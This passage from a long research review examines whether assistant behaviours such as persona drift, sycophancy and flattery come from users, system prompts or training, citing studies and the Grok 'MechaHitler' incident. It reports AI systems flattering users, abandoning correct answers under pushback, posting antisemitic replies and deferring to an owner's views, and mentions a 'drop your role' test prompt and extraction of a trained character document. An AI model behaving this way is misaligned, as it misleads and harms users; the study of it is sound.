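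*The Assistant Axis* used this design to look for drift. To measure it, the researchers wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for the replies that fully played a role, then subtracted the mean across roles from the mean for the default assistant. This gave them an activation direction, using a method similar to the one for building persona vectors for single traits. A higher reading along this direction means that the model's internal state is closer to its usual assistant state than to a character.

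They then held conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. Each subject had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, from five user characters with 20 topics each. The assistant had no system prompt. Readings drifted slightly but stayed in the normal range in coding and writing, and fell much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three assistant models and with each of the three models that played the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), so the quirks of one simulator are unlikely to explain it.

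The team converted about 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the reading on the assistant's next reply. The latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variance in the reading, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how much it changed from the previous reply. Readings were low after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or disclosed something painful, and high after requests for checklists and technical explanations.

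The regression doesn't establish that the history hardly matters. Some of the 53 to 77 per cent may come from telling a coding message from a therapy message. The change also depends on where the previous reply stood, which can be inferred only indirectly from the latest message. Most importantly, the simulated user wrote each message in response to the assistant, so a strange message at turn 12 may have been caused by the assistant's strange reply at turn 11. Submitting the turn 12 message alone, as in the fourth row of the table above, would directly test the effect of the history.

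A low reading is also only a moderate predictor of bad behaviour. In a separate experiment with 2,750 opening turns in different roles, each followed by 440 harmful questions, the reading on the opening turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Simulated users also drift out of character. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, while the same four models rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Repeating the full character description during the conversation reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent. Corrections that named the behaviour that had slipped reduced it by 87 per cent, but nothing eliminated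 it. When an experiment compares an anxious simulated user with a calm one, the two may therefore be more alike by the last turn than the researcher intended. Rating the simulated user as well as the assistant at each turn would reveal this.

### Whether drift keeps growing

If drift accumulated without limit, any sufficiently long conversation would end somewhere strange. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. At each turn they compare the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, q, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that reads the same conversation, p. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

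D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

They then regress the change in D from one turn to the next on its current level, D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t. If b is negative, high values tend to fall back and D settles near −a/b. In simulated shopping and airline conversations, D stayed within a fairly narrow band for the three models tested. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the level at which D settled, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

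The result for the reminders is more convincing, because it comes from changing the text and measuring the effect. The levelling off is weaker evidence about assistants. GPT-4.1 reads the same history, so if a conversation shifts both models in the same direction, the gap between them stays flat while both change. A negative b also tends to occur by chance in short series, and these ran for about ten turns. In the airline and shopping tests, the models were playing the customer. In a separate test, the initial instructions were to be formal and users later asked for a more conversational style, so a model could be counted as drifting for doing what the user had just asked.

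### Letting two copies talk

Another way to study the user's contribution is to remove the user and have two copies of the same model talk to each other. Whatever they converge on can't come from a user's replies, although the opening prompt still matters.

The best-known result is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that in more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of the model, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic, nearly wordless exchanges. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, after the mathematical term for a state that a system tends to settle into. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, so a small bias compounds over the turns. If this is right, the bias comes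 from the model, and the repeated exchange makes it extreme. A user who joined in could then have the same effect as the second copy, while a user who resisted would stop the bias from compounding.

Ko and Geiping tested how general this is. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either against a copy of themselves or against a different model, and represented the meaning of each reply as a point in space. Conversations between copies started close together for all the models, then moved to different regions depending on the model. The pattern remained when a neutral role replaced the debating roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

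One of their statistics is weaker evidence of separation between models than the repeated runs are. They divide the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies, and treat a value above 1 as separation. All eight models score between 1.50 and 4.08, but the ratio would exceed 1 even if the two models' replies had the same centre, because the average squared distance always equals the two spreads plus the squared distance between the centres.

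Pairing different models shows how much a partner matters. Let s_A and s_B be the final replies of models A and B when each talks to itself, and m_A the final reply of A when it talks to B. The pull on A is

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

which is 0 if A has not moved towards B and 1 if it has moved all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Because s_A appears in both brackets, random variation in it pushes α above zero even when the partner has no effect, so a model with variable replies can look easily led. Scoring a second self-conversation as if it were a mixed one would give the right baseline.

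The ratings of behaviour are easier to interpret. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 increased flattery in their partners' replies the most, and Claude Haiku made its partners comment more on the conversation itself. How much a model flatters can therefore depend on its partner, and some models shift more than others.

### How far agreement follows the user's stated view

Agreement with the user allows a particularly clean test, because a researcher can change the user's stated opinion and nothing else. The researcher asks the model the same question in three versions, in which the user favours a policy, opposes it or gives no view. Suppose the assistant supports the policy in 70, 30 and 45 per cent of replies respectively. Compared with giving no view, favouring the policy raises support by 25 points and opposing it lowers support by 15, a total difference of 40 points. The 45 per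 cent support when the user gives no view can't come from a stated opinion. The user's message should not include reasons, because a model that changes its answer after a good argument isn't necessarily flattering the user.

Recent work suggests that an assistant's tendency to agree with the user grows over a conversation. Leins and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Jain and colleagues that adding interaction context can increase this tendency. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which the accuracy lost by agreeing with the user compounded over several turns.

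Ko and Geiping's own debates offer a partial test with newer models. After every turn, the models answered a questionnaire that scored their stance from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. When no model was assigned a side, Grok still leaned towards support and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint, so some of the apparent yielding to a partner may be a return to the model's own default. The three-version test can distinguish yielding from such a return because the version without a stated view measures the default.

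### When user and model write the history together

After the first turn, the text that steers the assistant includes the assistant's own words, and the user is responding to those words too. The probability of a whole conversation is a product of alternating terms, where u_t is the user's message and a_t the assistant's reply at turn t:

P(conversation) = Π P_user(u_t | everything so far) × P_model(a_t | everything so far, u_t)

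Changing the user directly changes the first kind of term. It also changes the conversation history, which affects every later term, including the model's.

In an invented example, an assistant gives a warm first reply to 80 per cent of users who open with a boast and to 30 per cent of those who open calmly. Later in the conversation, it flatters boastful users 55 per cent of the time after a warm first reply and 25 per cent after a cool one, compared with 50 and 20 per cent for calm users. Overall, it flatters boastful users 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25 = 49 per cent of the time and calm users 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29 per cent. The boast therefore raises the rate of flattery by 20 points in total, but by only 5 points if the first reply is held fixed. The other 15 points arise because a boast makes a warm first reply more likely, which in turn makes later flattery more likely.

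If the assistant were instead warm in 30 per cent of first replies, however the user opens, and otherwise the same, the boast's total effect would fall to 5 points, even though the user did exactly the same thing. Anyone who claims that "the user steered the assistant into it", which companies and families dispute in lawsuits over harmful conversations, therefore needs to specify which assistant replied and whether its earlier replies count as part of the user's effect.

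These numbers can't come from logs alone, because users who boast may differ from other users in ways that also affect flattery, such as the persona they choose or how long they stay. Averages by turn number have a similar problem, because only users who wanted to continue reach turn 30. Users also may not notice what is happening. In an experiment with 246 participants, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people anticipated and judged a chatbot's behaviour better when the interface displayed readings of six traits from inside the model than when they had only the text.

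A developer with access to both logs and weights can do better by combining them. It can take a boastful user's conversation, reword the boast, generate a new reply from the assistant and have a simulated user continue the conversation, repeating this many times. It can also add a boast to a calm user's conversation. If flattery is 20 points higher in logged conversations that contain a boast, but rises by only 8 points when the developer adds one, at least some of the other 12 points are probably due to other traits of people who boast, or to the simulated user's failure to behave like them.

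## Telling persona instructions from trained character

Rewording the user's messages leaves the system prompt and the weights unchanged. If the assistant still calls the ice-cube plan brilliant when a calm user describes it, the praise could come from a line in the persona instructions or from a character the developer trained into the model. To tell which, a researcher has to vary both the prompt and the model.

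### Crossing models with prompts

The researcher pairs each of several models with each of several system prompts, sends every pair the same user messages, and collects many replies to each message. Suppose the researcher uses two models, two prompts (one for a warm manner and one for a blunt manner), and 100 messages, each a poor business plan. The table gives invented results for three habits.

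| Share of replies that | Model A, warm | Model A, blunt | Model B, warm | Model B, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call the user "friend" | 80% | 5% | 76% | 4% |
| end with a question | 60% | 58% | 15% | 17% |
| mock the user | 1% | 3% | 2% | 40% |

Calling the user "friend" follows the prompt. This doesn't make training irrelevant, since a third model might never have learned how warm people talk.

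Whether a reply ends with a question depends on the model, so the cause is in the weights or in something else that comes with the model, such as hidden instructions from the provider. The table can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

Mocking is common only when model B is given the blunt prompt, and the interaction is 40 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 36 points. The developer of model B can point out that the model is polite under the warm prompt, and the author of the blunt prompt can point out that model A is polite when given that prompt. Changing either the model or the prompt would stop most of the mockery.

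Published experiments of this kind usually report shares of variance. In *Stable Personas* (2026), several models played people with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of ADHD. The assigned character explained 92.3 per cent of the variance in the models' own questionnaire scores, and the choice of model explained 0.3 per cent. Yet the average score for the moderate character ranged from 15.7 for Claude to 22.1 for GPT-OSS. The model's share is tiny partly because the strong and weak characters differ so much, and it would have been much larger with three nearly identical characters.

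The answer also depends on the habit. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of ideas and models explained 41 per cent. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4 per cent, models 51 per cent, and repeated sampling from the same model and prompt 34 per cent. Collecting only one reply for each combination of model and prompt would have hidden the variance from sampling.

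*Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how much rewording a question changes a model's accuracy, separates chance from wording by splitting the variance of an outcome Y into three terms:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

D is the question, P is the version of the prompt and R is the run. The first term is large if some questions are harder than others, the second if the prompt matters for a given question, and the third if the same prompt gives different results on different runs. If each prompt is run only once for each question, the third term is included in the second and the prompt looks more important than it is.

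### Deleting lines and rewording them

Once the prompt seems to affect the behaviour, the next step is to find the line responsible. Suppose the persona instructions include "Match the user's tone", and the assistant flatters excited users in 60 per cent of replies (the rates here are again invented). A researcher can test five versions of that line.

1. The original line gives 60 per cent.
2. Deleting the line gives 20 per cent.
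3. An irrelevant line of the same length gives 22 per cent, so the length of the prompt has little effect.
4. Five rewordings, by different writers, give between 54 and 63 per cent.
5. The opposite instruction, to keep an even tone whatever the user does, gives 8 per cent.

The fourth version is the paraphrase control. The effect survives rewording, so it comes from the line's meaning. If the rewordings had given about 20 per cent, the effect would have come from the exact words, perhaps because the model had seen them in training.

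More than one writer should draft the persona instructions, because each writer has habits of their own. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two language models rewrite the same complaints in the voices of different personas, and a decision system then chose a remedy. Differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in decisions on the same complaint. Persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for 1.6 per cent. Another 39 per cent came from differences between personas on particular complaints that appeared in one model's rewrites but not the other's. A researcher with only one set of rewrites could have mistaken that 39 per cent for the effect of persona. The study changed user text, but the same problem affects system prompts.

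Deleting one line at a time also misses the influence of instructions that overlap. *Beyond Recall* (2026) tested this on written descriptions of a person, which a model used to personalise its answers. In 16 cases where the description had helped a great deal, the researchers replaced the sentence that best matched the question with filler of the same length. This had no clear effect, as one would expect if other sentences made the same point. Some of the variation came from rerunning the model, even at temperature 0. For a prompt with repeated themes, deleting whole groups of related lines makes more sense.

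### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. One came from a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

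The prompt is a convincing trigger because its new instruction concerned the subject Grok raised, and the trouble began within hours of the change. It is less clear how the model applied the instruction. Another model might have given the prescribed response only to questions about South Africa.

xAI then began to publish Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could watch the next change as it happened. On 6 July the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) compared the new text with the version from two months earlier. The old prompt had warned against automatic deference to mainstream media, and the new one told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

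On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People soon noticed that xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, and many assumed that line had caused the posts. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in pretraining or post-training was a more likely cause than one sentence that didn't mention Nazis.

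A few days later xAI blamed a different set of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update on the night of 7 July had added old instructions to those Grok received. xAI experimentally deleted parts of the text and identified three "operative lines". One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging.

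*Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's thread, lists all eleven added lines. Most of the other eight are harmless, such as a ban on links and an instruction to reply in the language of the post. xAI deleted all eleven, then reran the posts that had triggered the bad replies to check that the problem was gone.

This is the best-documented prompt deletion test in a public incident, but the thread gives no rates, and readers can't tell whether each of the three lines was enough on its own or all three were needed. Eleven lines have 2,048 possible subsets, so xAI probably tested only a few. xAI also reran the triggering posts after deleting the whole set and rebuilding the surrounding system, so the rerun can't show which of those changes was needed.

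The published prompt turned out to be incomplete. Anyone who had tested it line by line would have missed the lines that xAI later blamed. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, a news report from before the incident, had warned that there might be other changes the public couldn't see.

The faulty update may have been independent of the underlying language model, as xAI says, but the replies can't have been. The instructions to be blunt and match the tone of a thread contained no praise of Hitler, so the model must already have learned such material and produced it in response to them. Messing's view that training mattered is compatible with xAI's account, even though he was looking at a different line. To test whether training mattered, someone would have to give the eleven lines and the same threads to other companies' models and to earlier versions of Grok. If the other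 models became rude but never praised Hitler, the praise would be specific to one pairing of instructions and model, like the mockery in the table.

Musk partly blamed users, saying that Grok had been too compliant with their prompts. Engadget notes that Grok posted some of the hateful replies without being asked to, so user pressure can't explain all of them. But xAI said that the prompt lines responsible, particularly the instruction about tone and context, made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already expressed in a thread. This would have made any user pressure more effective.

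The New York Times ran a partial crossed test. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API under successive published prompts. When asked which side of politics had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the prompt of 6 July. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved right and about a third had moved left.

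If the reporters used the same weights throughout, the prompts caused these shifts. The leftward shifts suggest that a prompt's wording is an unreliable guide to its effect, since an editor who wants answers further right would hardly have asked for them. The reporters' method couldn't have reproduced the MechaHitler episode, though, because the interface didn't supply the threads on X or the hidden lines.

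Outsiders who can't see an assistant's prompt can still test whether its outputs have changed. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts a statistical test that compares two sets of outputs and flags a difference at a chosen significance level. The test is meant to detect ideological steering, but either a new prompt or new weights could produce a positive result.

Within days of the MechaHitler replies, the newly released Grok 4 was sometimes searching for Musk's opinion before answering questions about controversial topics, though no published instruction asked it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok, when asked for its own view, looked up what its maker or its maker's owner had said. xAI responded by adding a line to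 the prompt that called for independent analysis, using an instruction to correct behaviour that no instruction had caused. The same post describes how Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme, so its earlier replies had become part of its input.

### How an instruction becomes a trained trait

A developer that likes what a prompt does can train the effect into the model and then drop the prompt. This is called context distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the instructions c and the user's message x. Another copy, the student, sees only x. Training adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the loss for a version in which the student writes the replies y:

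L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift, averaged over every token of the reply. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this method to train the benefits of optimised system prompts into the weights. They report higher accuracy on their tasks than with the baseline methods.

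Suppose a line about warmth raises the rate of warm replies from 10 to 70 per cent. After distillation, the model is warm in 68 per cent of replies without the line and 70 per cent with it. In a deletion test, removing the line lowers the rate by 60 points in the old version and 2 in the new one, even though the text and the behaviour with the line in place are the same in both. If the developer keeps the line, the warmth is overdetermined, and someone who tests only the new version will conclude that the line never had much effect.

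*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) contains a real example of such a table. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to complete computer tasks without using more permissions than it needed. During training, the model was given a long prompt that included a reminder to do this. Afterwards, they tested the original and trained models under three prompts, and the table shows how often each model completed a task safely under each prompt.

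| | Full prompt | Security wording removed | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.7% | 60.9% | 58.0% |
| Trained model | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.4% |

The trained model performs almost as well without the prompt. The security wording added less than one point even before training, so the 36-point gain can't have come from copying its effect into the weights. Most of the gain came from the reward. The researchers included the prompt to get reinforcement learning started, and only a second training run without it would show whether it was necessary. The one-line version of the prompt also removed useful instructions about the interface, which explains some of the original model's decline.

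"Without a prompt" can mean several things. *When Context Returns* (2026), which also studies distillation, removes the text of the system message in its no-prompt condition but keeps the markers around it. The model still receives an empty system message, which may not have the same effect as leaving the message out.

Character training applies the same idea to a description of a whole personality. Lambert reports that in late 2025 Claude models began to describe a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. A researcher extracted long passages from the model, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models on the document. Someone who saw only the extracted text could easily have taken it for a leaked system prompt. Lambert adds that new traits tend to start in the product and move into post-training later. For ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI both instructed the model to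 use the style and rewarded it in training.

### A published recipe for character training

The companies don't disclose their full methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published theirs, along with the code and data, in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones.

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
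2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it. Preference training then treats the larger model's answers as better.
3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on them.

The constitution is a run-time instruction to one model, and training turns it into a trait of another. The results also bear on whether a trait depends on the choice of model. The researchers gave each model two traits, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had GLM 4.5 Air judge which it had chosen. Over 25,000 replies, this gives a ranking of about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving constitution. The choice of model would therefore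 seem to matter less in a crossed test of the trained models, even though each model's own weights now produce the character.

Maiya and colleagues tested how deeply each persona was ingrained by adding instructions, such as telling the model to ignore role-play and answer as its "real identity". A classifier then predicted the persona from the reply. Personas set by a system prompt often collapsed into a generic helpful assistant. Producing the persona by adding an activation direction worked well for Llama and Gemma but badly for Qwen. Trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average.

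Telling a model to drop any role it has been assigned is a better test of where a trait comes from than of how strong it is. A model whose system prompt assigns it a sarcastic role is following instructions when it drops that role, whereas a model trained to be sarcastic has no role to drop. Telling the model to stop being sarcastic would test the strength of the trait more directly.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model wrote the next one after the prompt "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. With only the second step of the recipe, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, because the models more often returned to the style of the first reply. The conversation can therefore weaken the effect of a trained character, as it does with instructions over many turns,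 but further training reduces this problem.

All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and GLM 4.5 Air served as both teacher and judge in some of the tests. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could make the results circular.

### Removing a trait that a prompt can call up

Training can also work in the opposite direction, by making a model stop responding to a persona instruction. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, separate the system prompt that asks for a persona from the persona the model expresses. They measure expression as the average score of the replies:

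E_p(θ; c, x) = E[ s_p(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x, c)

θ is the model's weights, c is the system prompt, x is the question, and s_p measures how strongly the reply y shows persona p. If c and x are fixed, any difference between two models must come from θ.

Before any editing, instructions were very effective at bringing out a persona, though their effect depended on both the trait and the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, instructions to be sycophantic produced average scores of 3.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.0 in both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. Instructions to be apathetic produced averages of only 2.4 in Llama and 3.1 in Qwen.

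To remove a persona, Li and colleagues collect answers to the same questions under an instruction that asks for it and one that asks for a desirable opposite, such as honest support instead of flattery. Subtracting the average activations gives a direction v. They then train the weights on the state just before the reply, with the loss

L = mean of max(0, s_target − s_opposite + m) + λ × (anchor term)

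where s is the projection of that state onto v and m is a margin. The first term pushes the state under the unwanted instruction below its level under the desirable one. The anchor term keeps the rest of the state close to the desirable case, so that the model still gives a sensible answer.

As a paraphrase control, the researchers tested the result on 50 new questions with five newly worded instructions. Sycophancy fell from 3.9 to 0 in Llama, from 4.0 to 0.8 in Qwen and from 4.0 to 0.9 in Gemma. The same system prompts that had produced almost constant flattery now produced little or none. Someone who varied only the prompt would have attributed the flattery to the instruction, although the instruction produces flattery only when the model's weights respond to it.

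Suppressing particular answers did much less. One older method, tried on rudeness in Llama, lowered a measure of how much of the original answers could be recovered, from 0.219 to 0.042, but the model stayed almost as rude using different words. Another method seemed to remove the rudeness only because most of the model's output was too garbled to judge.

The edit lowered Llama's scores on general tests by 3 to 5 points, depending on the persona. The same judge model selected the training examples and scored the results. When an attacker model rewrote the request five times and the researchers kept the most sycophantic reply, Llama's sycophancy score rose from 0.02 to about 1. Some of that rise would occur by chance, since the highest of five scores tends to exceed a single score. The formal definition of success requires the model to show little of the persona under every prompt that asks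 for it, and no finite set of prompts can establish that.

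## Comparing base models, checkpoints and swapped training data

Testing each model with each prompt can show that a habit comes from the model, but not whether pretraining or post-training produced it. To separate the effects of these stages, researchers compare copies of a model saved at different points in training, or train models that share one stage and differ in another.

The simplest comparison is to ask a base model and the assistant made from it the same questions. If the assistant praises 50 per cent of poor business plans and the base model praises 20 per cent, post-training seems to have added 30 percentage points, though the base model's rate depends heavily on how the researcher posed the question.

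### Which speaker the base model imitates

Suppose a researcher presents the ice-cube plan to a base model in three framings (the figures here are invented). The model praises the plan in 20 per cent of continuations when it appears as a forum post followed by "Reply:", 3 per cent when it appears in an investor's private notes, and 45 per cent when it follows the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". If the post-trained model praises the plan 50 per cent of the time, post-training has added 30, 47 or 5 points, depending on which framing is used for comparison.

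Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of personas. In simplified form,

P(reply | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) × P(reply | context, speaker)

where the sum runs over everyone who might plausibly be writing. If the forum thread suggests a supportive friend with probability 0.25 and a sceptical trader with probability 0.75, and they praise the plan 65 and 5 per cent of the time, the overall rate is 20 per cent. Another framing changes the probabilities of the speakers, and the rate changes with them. Post-training, Kang and colleagues argue, makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context. An assistant therefore has something like a default rate of praise, while a base model has a separate rate for each framing.

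One study compared seven base models with their assistant versions at continuing the human side of a dialogue. The base models received the dialogue as plain text, and the assistants also received an instruction to simulate the user. The assistants gave their own text much higher probability than text written by people, whereas the base models gave the two nearly equal probability. Prompting each type of model in the way that suits it makes sense for choosing a simulator, but it makes attribution harder because the models differ in their prompts as well as their weights.

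Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave base models three sample answers before each question, once with their formatting and once without it. If a base model writes headers only after samples that contain headers, it is copying the samples. Even with this control, the researchers used the base models only as a reference and drew their conclusions from the later checkpoints.

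### Fairer comparisons

Researchers can address this by using several framings, including at least one in which the speaker isn't an assistant, and reporting the results for all of them. They can also run both models in both formats to separate the effects of weights and format. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this with 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, giving base models the chat markers of their assistant versions and assistants plain text. The format changed the size of some effects but neither created nor removed sycophancy.

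When a test involves defending an earlier answer, it helps to write that answer for the model so that every checkpoint starts from the same one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) does this with 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Each trial contains a personal moral story, a verdict the researchers wrote in the assistant's turn, and a user message that opens with an opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral filler line. The trials with a filler line show how often the verdict changes without an opinion or challenge.

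Free text from a base model is hard to grade, since it may wander off or invent the user's next question. Scoring fixed answers avoids this. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. They asked each question once as it stood and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. Two quantities describe the result:

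lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The suggested answer overtakes the model's own only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a suggestion has a push of 1.5 on both a base model with a lead of 1 and an assistant with a lead of 4, only the base model changes its answer. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between about two and twenty, so someone who counted only changed answers could conclude that it had made the models less sycophantic, when it had mostly made them more confident.

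Scoring fixed answers also has limits. Yao and colleagues measured a single token, and the model might give a different answer if it generated reasoning first in a longer reply. A researcher could score "likely to fail" against "likely to succeed" for the ice-cube plan, but this would miss the gushing tone of a reply that predicts failure.

### A series of checkpoints

If a developer has published checkpoints from the stages between the base model and the finished assistant, a researcher can run the same test on each one and see where the rate of a behaviour changes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public series of checkpoints for Olmo 2, Olmo 3, Olmo 3.1 and Tülu 3 (a set of post-trained versions of Llama 3.1).

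In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. In the rebuttal test, the model answers a maths or medical question and the user then objects, at first simply and later with arguments and citations. The score is the rate at which the model changes correct answers to wrong ones. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports, so 50 per cent is neutral. The advice test measures how far the model validates people, avoids direct guidance and accepts their assumptions. The results for Olmo 3 follow.

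| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The stage at which Olmo 3 became sycophantic depends on which of the three behaviours is tested. Flattery in personal advice rises by 31 points at supervised fine-tuning. Agreement with opinions rises most in the last stage, by 11.7 points. Giving in to rebuttals is most common in the base model.

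Yang and colleagues dispute the view, previously held by many researchers, that preference training is to blame for sycophancy. In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92 per cent of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

The small increases are better evidence than the 92 per cent, because a ratio of total scores includes what the base model already did before fine-tuning. On the opinion test, the fine-tuned Olmo 3 has 85 per cent of the final score. But the score rose by 21.9 points after pretraining, and fine-tuning contributed only 8 of those points, or 37 per cent, while reinforcement learning contributed 53 per cent. For Tülu 3 on the same test, preference training added 7.2 of 21.4 points. Preference training is therefore a minor contributor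 in most, though not all, of these cases.

A missing checkpoint can reverse the apparent effect of a training stage. On the rebuttal test, where a lower score means a firmer model, SmolLM3 scores 65.9 per cent as a base model, 24.5 per cent after midtraining and 53.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Midtraining lowered the score by 41 points, and fine-tuning then raised it by 29. Without the midtraining checkpoint, fine-tuning would seem to have made the model firmer, because the score would appear to fall from 65.9 to 53.4 per cent.

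### What a jump leaves open

A jump shows when a behaviour appeared. The jump at supervised fine-tuning is Δ(fine-tuning, {pretraining}) in the earlier notation, which is the effect of fine-tuning on a model with that particular pretraining. The same fine-tuning might have little effect on another base model, and a later stage may bring out something that an earlier one had prepared.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a case of such preparation. He asked models whether statements, some of them containing a negation, were true. He also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the answer from a network's activations. The probes were nearly always right, even in several base models that answered poorly. Post-training corrected the answers. Comparing checkpoints by their answers alone would therefore make the ability appear to originate in post-training, although the base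 model already contained the information.

Changing the training data directly gives better evidence about what a stage contributes. Laubrock fine-tuned models on two datasets that were identical except that one also contained 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. These examples improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages, so that it tended to rate AI-written messages as more human than those written by people. The reversed answers matched those of a probe that Laubrock had trained on the base model's activations for news texts. The 2,000 examples seem to have taught the model to use a distinction it already had, which gave the wrong answers for chat, so neither the base model nor the new data would explain the error alone.

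### Cross-tuning

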